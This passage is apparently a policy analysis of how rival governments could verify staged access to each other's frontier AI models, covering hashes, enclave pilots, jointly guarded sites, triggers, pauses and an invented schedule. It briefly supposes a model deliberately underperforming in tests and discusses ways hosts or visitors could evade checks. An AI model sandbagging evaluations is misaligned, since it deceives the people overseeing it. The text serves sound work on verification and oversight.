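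A careful cheat would substitute a cheaper model only some of the time, a case considered in *API-TAIL* (2026). If the cheaper model gave one answer in ten, the mathematics score would fall by only 1.1 points. Assuming the answers were independent, a visitor would need more than 7,000 answers from each service to tell that drop from chance. Services can also differ for honest reasons, because providers choose their own randomness settings and hidden prompts, usually without publishing them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the published weights, but a deviation does not prove intent to deceive.

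The method in *API-TAIL* reduces the problem by comparing a service's answers with those from a copy of the model that the auditor runs. American evaluators could use it to check an open Chinese model, but Chinese evaluators checking a closed American model would have no copy to run, so they would depend more on attestation.

### Models the host does not declare

Hashes and attestation cover only the models that a host declares. The IAEA checks a government's declarations about nuclear material against its own inspections and public information. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, thinks researchers could quickly build a public database of model releases, scientific papers and chip shipments, because they would need nobody's permission. Krawec rates compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware as much less feasible, since no international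 body has the power to demand them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The device could help inspectors find undeclared work in a data centre they already knew about, but not in a hidden one. Intelligence agencies might notice the effects of a powerful secret model in the economy or on the battlefield. Scher and Thiergart warn that two of the most important uses of such a model, AI research and cyber operations, would be harder to detect.

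Even when the host supplies the right model, the model may deliberately underperform in tests, and no check of its identity would reveal that.

### Logging every query or keeping the tests secret

The host wants to log every query so that it can count them and look for signs that the visitors are distilling the model or searching for weaknesses to attack. The visitors don't want a log, because the host could use it to learn what their tests contain and what their government knows and fears.

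Companies usually rely on contracts in which the developer promises not to keep the evaluator's questions and the evaluator promises not to misuse the answers. Leaks can still happen by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models. Rival governments would have even less reason to rely on a promise, since neither could inspect the other's servers to see whether it had kept a copy.

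One compromise is to give the host only a few facts about each session. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points to an OpenAI system that releases only predefined, limited safety signals from private sessions, and argues that users should be able to inspect each disclosure. Under a schedule, the host might learn the number of queries, their total length and their broad subjects, and the visitor would see exactly what the host had received. The host could then enforce a limit on queries, but still could not tell safety tests from distillation.

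### The enclave pilots

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried to protect both sides' secrets at once. It worked with Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how the pilot worked:

1. Each organisation kept its real material on its own server and published an invented version with the same format.
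2. A researcher wrote the test using the invented versions and submitted the code, with rules on how it could use the real material.
3. Both organisations read and approved the code, checked the enclave's attestation and could review a shared log of every action.
4. The real model and questions travelled, encrypted, to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. It ran the test, sent the result to the researcher, deleted everything and shut down.

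The pilot was very small, using GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, as the "secret" model and five rows of a public set of biology questions as the "secret" test. Creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, of which only 71 seconds were spent moving the files and running the test. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a procedure, but neither had any real secrets to protect in it.

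A second pilot did so in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested a Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an AI auditing research institute. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

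In the second pilot, each organisation wanted to read the other's programs before giving them access to its own material, but some of those programs were trade secrets too. OpenMined's software lets a participant hide parts of its code as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Adapting all of Gemini's code to this rule would have taken too much engineering, so some of it stayed uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted.

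Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders could not independently rebuild one part of the software, the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report, and the whole test ran on a single GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI could accept these weaknesses because it had some reason to trust the company it was working with, but a Chinese evaluator would be relying on its rival to certify the rival's own machine.

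AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, and according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. The host would object to giving a rival's evaluators the same access, because thousands of unfiltered answers could leave without its knowledge. The two sides could instead agree on a marking program that runs inside the enclave and releases only the results. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is useless for distillation.

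A sealed log could add some protection for the host. The enclave would hash each question together with a random number and give the host only the hashes. After the visit, the host would choose some hashes at random and the visitors would have to reveal the questions behind them. If 200 of 10,000 questions broke the rules, opening 100 would have about an 87 per cent chance of exposing at least one. The visitors would lose the secrecy of 1 per cent of their questions, and the two governments might still argue over whether a question was a breach.

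### A neutral or jointly guarded site

Fixed tests suit an enclave because both sides can approve the code beforehand. Visitors who want to follow up a surprising answer, fine-tune the model or study its activations need more freedom. Scher and Thiergart think enclaves might support such work, but it would be very complex to specify in advance which code each side approves and what the visitors may see. They suggest that inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust might work better.

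Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both parties build, maintain and guard together. The host's own machines would produce commitments as they ran. Later, the host would bring the original data to the shared site, and the machines there would check it against the commitments and run the visitor's secret tests. Each side would inspect all the hardware first and monitor it continuously afterwards. The host would learn nothing about the tests, and the visitor would receive only the results.

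The site might be in a third country or in one of the rival states. If it were in the host's country, the host's police could enter it in a crisis. If it were abroad, the host would have to send its most valuable model out of the country, and might need an export licence. Joint guards reduce these risks but put people from both governments close to the machines.

Today's enclaves offer limited protection from anyone who can physically reach them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025 that could let someone with access to a machine extract an enclave's secrets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers gave up some resistance to physical attack to keep enclaves fast, so users must also trust whoever secures the building. When the host owns the building, a visitor cannot rely on an enclave alone to keep its tests secret, so guards from both sides would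 be part of the technical protection.

### Whether the technology would withstand a state

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that the problem of proving that a tested model was also the deployed one was nearly solved in theory, and estimated that the technology would take one to four years to develop. Less than two years later, the second pilot showed that outsiders could test a commercial model without either side exposing its secrets, but it did not check whether the model was the same one Google's customers use.

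Scher and Thiergart's larger doubt was whether existing AI chips could resist a wealthy state. Nobody had tested the chips hard enough in the real world to be confident, and fixing a basic flaw could take several years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a 2026 account of Scher and Thiergart's work, repeats the doubt.

In 2024, Nvidia's enclaves worked on only one GPU at a time, while the largest models need many. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also found that Nvidia's H100 chips left their own memory and the links between them unprotected. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so an enclave can now cover several GPUs. That would help an American host more than a Chinese one, because US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips.

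Trusting the chip manufacturer is harder between these two countries than between companies. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users unless the computer's owner and the chip's maker collude against them. A Chinese evaluator testing an American model would probably depend on an American cloud company and on chips from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, and Washington could put pressure on all of them. American evaluators would have the same worry if a Chinese host used Huawei chips. Inspecting a finished chip would not remove the risk, because Harack and colleagues know of no way to verify the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

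The two sides could run each test twice, on an American chip and a Chinese one, but Schnabl and colleagues note that using several kinds of enclave makes a result more trustworthy while putting secrets at greater risk. A cheat would have to corrupt both chips to fake matching results, but would need to break only one to steal the model or the questions.

The most direct estimate of the work involved comes from Harack and colleagues, who concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that governments would use AI for their most sensitive work. Checking one model at one site is a smaller job than monitoring every large data centre, so states could verify some steps of a schedule sooner. The last step would still need much the same secure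 hardware and shared building.

One proposal is to attach devices to a data centre's network that could produce commitments about all the traffic passing through. The devices would not need the latest chip technology, so the two countries could manufacture them together and inspect each other's work. Some might take only several months to develop, but the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are unclear.

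Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would combine several sources of evidence so that none has to be perfect. They describe six layers:

| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what the chips ran | Depends on suppliers the rival may not trust |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data to compare with the declared work | Needs new devices and analysis methods |
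| Sensors, such as power meters | A check that declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who see a violation | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence the host did not choose to provide | Adversarial, and hard for others to confirm |

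Governments could use the last three layers now, but Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the first three until research makes substantial progress. They designed the layers to oversee thousands of chips running for months, so they would be better at exposing an undeclared training run than at catching a visitor who misused a few thousand queries.

The value of combining layers depends on how independent they are. Three layers that each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation would together catch 87.5 per cent of violations if their failures were unrelated. But a single government might control the chip supplier, guard the data centre and threaten the staff, so all three layers could fail together.

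### Whether the two offers match

The two governments can easily compare the queries, documents and days of working connection in an offer by counting them in a shared log like the one in the 2024 pilot. Comparing the models themselves is harder, because each side may want to know that the other's model is about as capable as its own before revealing how capable its own is.

Trask and colleagues explain enclaves with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Each sends their balance to a program that both have read, which reveals only who has more. Similarly, before a step began, two governments could put both models through the same tests in an enclave, and the program would reveal only whether the scores were within ten points of each other. Each side could write half the questions and keep them secret from the other.

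This would not prove that either government had offered its best model. The program could show that one model was better at hacking and the other at biology, but the governments would have to negotiate how much each lead should count.

A nuclear dispute shows how hard such a negotiation can be. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than results from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

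### When solving one problem makes another worse

Daley argues that verification problems in AI make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis may not help, because a tool that finds violations in the data can also find secrets there.

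Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs, but the same cycle could develop around access to a model. Suppose the visitors hide their questions in an enclave to stop the host from training on them. The host can no longer check them for signs of distillation, so it insists that only scores leave the enclave. The visitors then get a surprisingly low score and cannot read the answers to find out why. They suspect that the model is underperforming and ask to examine its activations, which would expose more of the host's engineering than the questions did.

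The argument is less convincing for the check on the model's identity. The visitor can learn almost nothing about the weights from a hash, so a better identity check adds little risk for the host. Daley warns that a series of attestations can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a new hash would similarly reveal that the host had changed its model. The host could hide the timing of real changes by publishing a new commitment with a new random number every week, whether or not the model had changed.

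Daley proposes slowing the cycle with a requirement called filterability, under which inspectors can learn whether a state is complying without learning its other secrets, and the inspected state can check what they collected. A fixed test that releases only a score comes close to meeting this requirement, but an open conversation does not, because the answer that reveals a dangerous ability may also be the one a distiller or an attacker wants. A jointly guarded site, where visitors can read the full answers but must leave the transcripts behind, partly solves this problem.

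### Checks at each step

In the table, "workable now" means two governments could use the method with existing tools, "piloted" means cooperating organisations or researchers have tried it, and "unproven" means nobody has shown it would work between hostile states. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Step | Is it the real model? | Did the visitors keep to the agreed tests? | Are the offers comparable? |
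|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | **Workable now** for crude substitutions, by comparing answers | **Workable now** for counting queries, if the host may log them; **unproven** for detecting distillation | **Workable now** for public models |
| Queries without safeguards | **Piloted** on a small model, with hashes and attestation | **Piloted** for fixed tests in an enclave; **unproven** for open conversation | **Unproven** for secret models |
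| Log-probabilities | **Workable now** for noticing some changes during a visit; **unproven** if the host alters the scores | **Workable now** for limiting queries, if the host may log them | **Workable now** for the number of scores and queries |
| Fine-tuning | **Unproven** | **Unproven** if the training examples must stay secret | **Workable now** for counting training runs; **unproven** for what they reveal |
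| Activations through an interface | **Unproven** | **Unproven** | **Unproven**, since models differ in design |
| Weights at a controlled site | **Workable now** for matching the files to a hash; **unproven** for showing that the host uses them elsewhere | **Workable now** for reviewing the visitors' report; **unproven** against state-backed theft | **Workable now** for time and staff; **unproven** for the models |

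## What should trigger the next step, a pause or a rollback?

Once two governments have checked a step, they need rules for what happens next. They could tie the next step to a set date, a matching offer from the other government, a passed check, or a new AI ability that makes closer inspection urgent. A dishonest government can exploit any of these triggers, and most can also stall a schedule between honest governments.

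### Moving forward

A date is the simplest trigger. For example, visitors might be allowed to query a model from 1 March and see its log-probabilities from 1 June. No one has to judge either side's conduct, so neither side can delay the schedule by disputing it. But a dishonest visitor only has to wait until June to get more access, and a host can waste the time before then by issuing visas slowly. Dates work better for ending access. If a permission lapses on a fixed day unless both governments renew it, a visitor gains nothing by waiting.

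With a matching rule, each side opens a step only if the other opens a comparable one. A host can exploit the rule by offering a model it was about to retire. The schedule can also stall if each government waits for the other to go first, or if they honestly disagree about whether two models are comparable. A simultaneous start prevents the waiting but doesn't resolve the disagreement, so the governments should name the models before they set the date.

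A passed check is better evidence of good conduct, but each government would be judging its rival and could find fault whenever further access became inconvenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measurements and success criteria before they see any results. This would make it harder to raise the standard afterwards, but a host could still prepare for checks it knew about.

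Honest governments will also fail some checks by accident. Suppose each government has to pass three checks at each of the three moves between four steps, and each check wrongly fails an honest government one time in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that both governments pass all 18 checks is

0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15 per cent

Allowing one repeat of any failed check raises this to 83 per cent, but it also helps cheats. If a check catches a cheat 40 per cent of the time, requiring two failures reduces that to 16 per cent. The repeat should therefore use a better method. For example, if the answers from two services don't match, the host could offer attestation instead of another comparison.

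A jump in a model's abilities is the most awkward trigger. Often only the host's developers know what an unreleased model can do. If reporting a dangerous ability obliges the host to open the model to its rival, the host has a reason to hide it. The rival, in turn, can exaggerate the danger of any model it wants to inspect.

A workable rule could set an earliest date for each step and require both governments to pass the checks and name comparable models before the step begins. A new ability in a model would trigger an extra test but not unlock deeper access.

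### When danger arrives before trust

Claude Mythos shows why the extra test has to be separate. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of the model in April 2026 the turning point that revived US-China talks on AI risk. The same announcement gave Washington its best reason to keep Chinese evaluators away. A more dangerous model is more important to examine, but it is also more harmful if misused. In the earlier example, a host needed 75 per cent confidence in its rival before granting full access. Doubling both the possible gain and the possible loss would not change that figure.

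The host can still answer a narrow question about its model. The two governments could run a fixed set of tests in an enclave and release only the scores, so visitors would learn whether the model could break into a copy of a bank's systems but not how. The host could also warn its rival about flaws in widely used software once a fix was ready. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that each side might commit to contacting the other between scheduled meetings when something urgent happens. Officials could then use that contact to ask for a test.

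An emergency test of this kind should not count as a clean step, because the visitors would have had almost no chance to misbehave. Visitors who see only a score also cannot tell why it is low, so the rival would have to accept that uncertainty or offer something substantial in return for a closer look.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback stops further losses without recovering earlier ones. How long the damage lasts depends on what the visitor took.

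Copied answers are useful to a rival's developers until their own models can do better. The host can sometimes fix a weakness that visitors have found, for instance by retraining a filter after they learn a phrase that gets past it. A trick that exploits the way most developers train their models may have no quick fix.

Stolen weights are the worst case, because the host cannot add safeguards to a copy it doesn't control. The host can release a better model and let the stolen one fall behind commercially, but the copy keeps its dangerous abilities, so one that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2030.

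A host should therefore plan each early step as though the rival will abuse it. If a step allows 5,000 queries and the answers average 2,000 tokens, the rival's developers will at worst receive ten million tokens, or about 40 megabytes of text. The 5,000 queries are a thirtieth of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, whose campaign was the smallest of the three it reported in February. A host that could not accept this loss should not open the step, however good the rival's record. This kind of limit does not work for the weights, so at the last step the host has to rely on the security of the site.

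### Permissions that expire

Audit findings also go out of date when a company changes its systems, so Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification". Each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate is suspended until someone reviews the change. A schedule could apply the same rule to permissions. Each permission would cover one model version, identified by its hash, and would lapse when the host replaced that version unless both governments renewed it.

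The rule needs some adjustment for rivals. A company has a reason to help with the review because it wants its certificate back, but a host may be glad to see the visitors leave and could end an awkward visit by releasing a trivial update. The agreement should require the host to announce changes in advance, as Brundage and colleagues ask companies to do, and to keep the old version running for the visitors until the step ends.

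The two governments would also have to agree on which changes to a model should end a permission. A developer can change what a model does for its users without altering the weights, by adding a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some requests to a different model. But if every edit ended a permission, the visitors would hardly ever have access. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, and acknowledge that specialists do not yet agree on how large a change in ability should require a new certificate. Governments might decide that new weights or a new tool ends a permission, while a reworded system prompt only has to be recorded.

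Hosts will sometimes refuse visitors' requests. Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should count the refusal against it. They cite standards from financial auditing, where an auditor who cannot get enough evidence may qualify or withhold an opinion. They also want a fair way to arbitrate disagreements.

The inference is weaker between rival states, because even an honest government has many secrets. Suppose a visitor thinks there is an even chance that the host is concealing a breach, and that a host with a breach to conceal would refuse a particular request 80 per cent of the time. The meaning of a refusal then depends on how often an honest host would refuse the same request:

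| How often an honest host refuses | Chance of a breach after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 70% | 53% |

The governments can make refusals more informative by listing in advance what visitors may never see, such as military uses of the model. A host that refuses anything else would have to offer another way to answer the visitors' question. If it offers none, the step should remain incomplete. The visiting government should not treat the refusal as proof of cheating, especially when the two governments have no arbitrator they both accept.

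### Who decides that something has gone wrong?

Washington and Beijing already face a simpler version of this question as they set up their alert channel. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States proposed the channel for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Neither government has publicly defined such an incident. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria for reporting, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

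*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, is the most detailed proposal for the channel. They define an incident as a single event, such as a malfunction or a theft, that endangers lives or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude hostile acts attributed to a state and problems that develop slowly, and they don't want officials to use the channel to argue over who was responsible. These limits give both governments less reason to ignore a call.

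But they also exclude the most likely dispute in an access schedule, which is suspected distillation by a visiting team. It builds up over weeks, puts nobody in immediate danger, and can't be raised without accusing the rival state. The channel that Elmgren and Koh describe would cover theft of weights by criminals but not by the rival's own evaluators. A schedule therefore needs a separate procedure for breaches.

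The criteria for that procedure would be hard to write. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten documented cases. Five cases qualified for international coordination and two for a milder alert. The other three, including an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin, qualified for neither.

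Gomez and colleagues also found that existing laws often apply only after harm has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that California, New York and China are converging on prompt reporting of serious incidents, and gives weight theft as an example from the California law. The three may agree on prompt reporting, but a rule that applies only after harm would be of little use in an access schedule, because the host might know that the weights had been stolen and never learn what the rival did with them.

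A short list of events that count immediately would avoid this problem. International health rules take that approach to smallpox, requiring countries to report even a single case. Gomez and colleagues propose such a list for AI, made up of weight theft, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a developer's loss of control over a model. A schedule could add the discovery of an undeclared recording device at a controlled site.

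Distillation needs a different kind of trigger, because no single query does any noticeable harm. European financial rules require banks to add together computer failures that have the same cause. Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring persistent low-level harms for abnormal changes in their rate, as banks do with fraud. A host could agree with the visitors on an expected range for the number, length and subjects of their queries, and ask for an explanation when the pattern moved outside it. Governments should find it easier to agree on when to request an explanation than on when to accuse each other.

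Someone must then judge the explanation. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the US State Department could run the American end of the alert channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main government contact for American AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. A better model for handling a disputed breach may be the standing dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, based partly on the two countries' existing military agreement on safety at sea. It would include technical officials and industry representatives, and review incidents afterwards. Industry must take part because the developer holds the records of what the visitors asked. Lim and Kok note that the private sector is missing from the plans for the alert system.

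The procedure also depends on someone answering. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the US bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the AI channel and use it regularly between emergencies. Evaluators in daily contact with their hosts would already be used to communicating regularly. The schedule could also impose an automatic pause if a complaint received no reply within two working days.

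### An invented schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It allows few remote queries and puts the riskier work at controlled sites.

| Step | Working days | Test of compliance | Matching rule | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 5,000 queries to the public product | 20 | Shared count of queries; comparison with the answers customers get | Each side names its most capable public model | Pause, then repeat the step |
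| 2. 5,000 more queries, safeguards on, with log-probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens | 20 | Questions keep to the agreed subjects; scores show no change of model | Same number of queries and scores | Pause, then tighter terms; back to step 1 if the breach is proved |
| 3. Queries without safeguards, and fine-tuning by the host, at a controlled site | 30 | Files match the published hash; no transcripts leave | Models score within ten points of each other on a secret joint test | End the visit; back to step 2 |
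| 4. Study of activations and weights at a jointly guarded site | 30 | Both sides inspect the machines; the host reviews the visitors' report | Same days, staff and documents, starting at the same moment | Close all access; withdraw if any weights have left |

Ten working days of review follow each of the first three steps. The whole schedule takes 130 working days, or 26 weeks.

Suppose Countries A and B begin on the same Monday, and the exchange goes well. On day 12 a fault cuts off one team for two days, so those days don't count toward either country's schedule. During the second step, A's evaluators notice that the log-probabilities have shifted slightly overnight. B explains that its developer moved the model to different chips, and shows that the files still match the published hash. The third step ends without incident.

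Even then, the fourth step isn't automatic, because a dishonest rival might have behaved well only to get access to the weights. A and B go ahead because their joint site has reduced what a thief could take, so each needs less confidence in the other. They finish two days late.

Suppose the second step goes badly. By day 14, B's evaluators have sent A's model 3,500 queries. Of these, 1,400 ask for long, worked solutions to programming problems, twice the share in the agreed test plan. A's developer suspects distillation. B replies that nobody can test a model's hacking ability without asking about programming.

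A pauses the step for ten working days. The rules require A to state its evidence and to give up its own access to B's model during the pause. A then picks 100 of the programming questions at random, and B shows how its evaluators marked the answers. The evaluators marked most of the answers but not all, and there is no record of where the answers went afterwards. When the pause ends, A still has good reason to be suspicious but can't prove anything.

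The schedule does not require A to settle the matter. The remaining 1,500 queries move to the controlled site, where B's team can read the answers but must leave the transcripts behind. The same terms apply to A's team in B, and the step counts as clean only if both teams complete it without another unexplained pattern. Suppose A's confidence in B had risen from 50 to 62.5 per cent after the first step, as in the earlier example. If a distiller was twice as likely as an honest tester to produce the pattern, that confidence falls to about 45 per cent. This is lower than at the start, so A has good reason to delay any decision about the weights.

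A would gain very little from a full withdrawal. B may already have seven million tokens of answers, and would keep them. The move to the controlled site protects the remaining answers, so by leaving, A would mainly lose its own view of B's model. A can tolerate an unresolved suspicion because it accepted a possible loss of ten million tokens when it opened the step.

The responses differ in how much evidence they need and how they end:

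| Response | Who can order it | What it requires | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Either government | A pattern outside the expected range | With a reply, due in two working days |
| Pause | Either government, which also gives up its own access | Stated evidence | Automatically, after ten working days |
| Tighter terms for both | Either government | A suspicion that survives the pause | When both sides complete the step cleanly |
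| Rollback | Either government, after a joint review | Proof, or a second unexplained pattern | When both agree to try again with a later model |
| Withdrawal | Either government | Stolen weights, or simply a decision to leave | Only through new negotiations |

Anthropic did something like tightening the terms in 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude but said it would still allow safety testing.

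Pauses are easy to misuse. A government could order one whenever its own model was about to be examined, and losing access to the rival's model would deter it only if it valued that access. It would help to limit each government to two pauses per step and to exclude trade disputes from the permitted grounds. Bessent said in November that competition over AI would not affect the understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military decisions, AsiaOne reported. Each side gives up little by keeping that understanding. A government would be more tempted to withhold access to a valuable model during an argument over chips, and it could probably find a technical pretext. But it would have to put its evidence in writing, where the rival's specialists could challenge it.

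### When models change faster than the steps

The invented schedule takes half a year, but by late 2026 developers sometimes replaced a model within weeks. If every new version restarted the schedule, the two governments would need ten weeks to complete the first two steps and the review between them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos, so visitors who started on the day of the announcement would have had to start again a week before finishing the second step, and at that pace they would never reach a controlled site.

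Letting each new version inherit its predecessor's permissions would be faster but more dangerous. Visitors who had earned access to one model's weights would immediately get access to its successor's, even though no outsider had examined the new model and its weights might be worth far more to a thief.

A better rule would separate the rival's record of conduct from the findings about a particular model. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to how quickly things change. Auditors would examine a company's governance and security once or twice a year, do extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatically monitor a service's day-to-day behaviour. In a schedule, states can build trust in the parts that change slowly, such as the visiting institution, the guards, site security and the complaints procedure. If a team has left its transcripts behind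 on three visits, that record is still relevant when the host trains a new model.

When the host replaces its model, what the visitors learned about the old one may no longer be true. They have to check again whether the host has supplied the model it uses, what that model can do, whether its safeguards work and whether it underperforms in tests. The two governments also have to check that their models are still comparable.

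The invented schedule could reserve five working days to check each new version. The host would publish a new hash, and both models would take a fixed set of tests in an enclave. If the scores had changed by less than ten points, the visitors would resume at the step they had reached. With a new version every eight weeks, the checks would take up an eighth of the time that each version is the latest. Both governments would still have to make a new decision on access to the weights for each new version.

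Visitors can repeat old tests in five days but can't design new ones, so they could miss a kind of danger that nobody had thought to test for. A large jump in the scores would send the new model back to the first step when visitors most wanted to examine it more deeply. They would then have to rely on the emergency tests, which would leave doubts because visitors would see only a score.

A host could also avoid an examination by replacing its model just beforehand, for example the day before the fourth step. The duty to keep the old version available would make that less useful. Storing the old version costs little, though the host would have to set aside machines to run it. Examining the old model would reveal little about the current danger, but it could still show whether the host was honest. If visitors find an ability that the host denied, they have reason to doubt its statements about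 the new model too.
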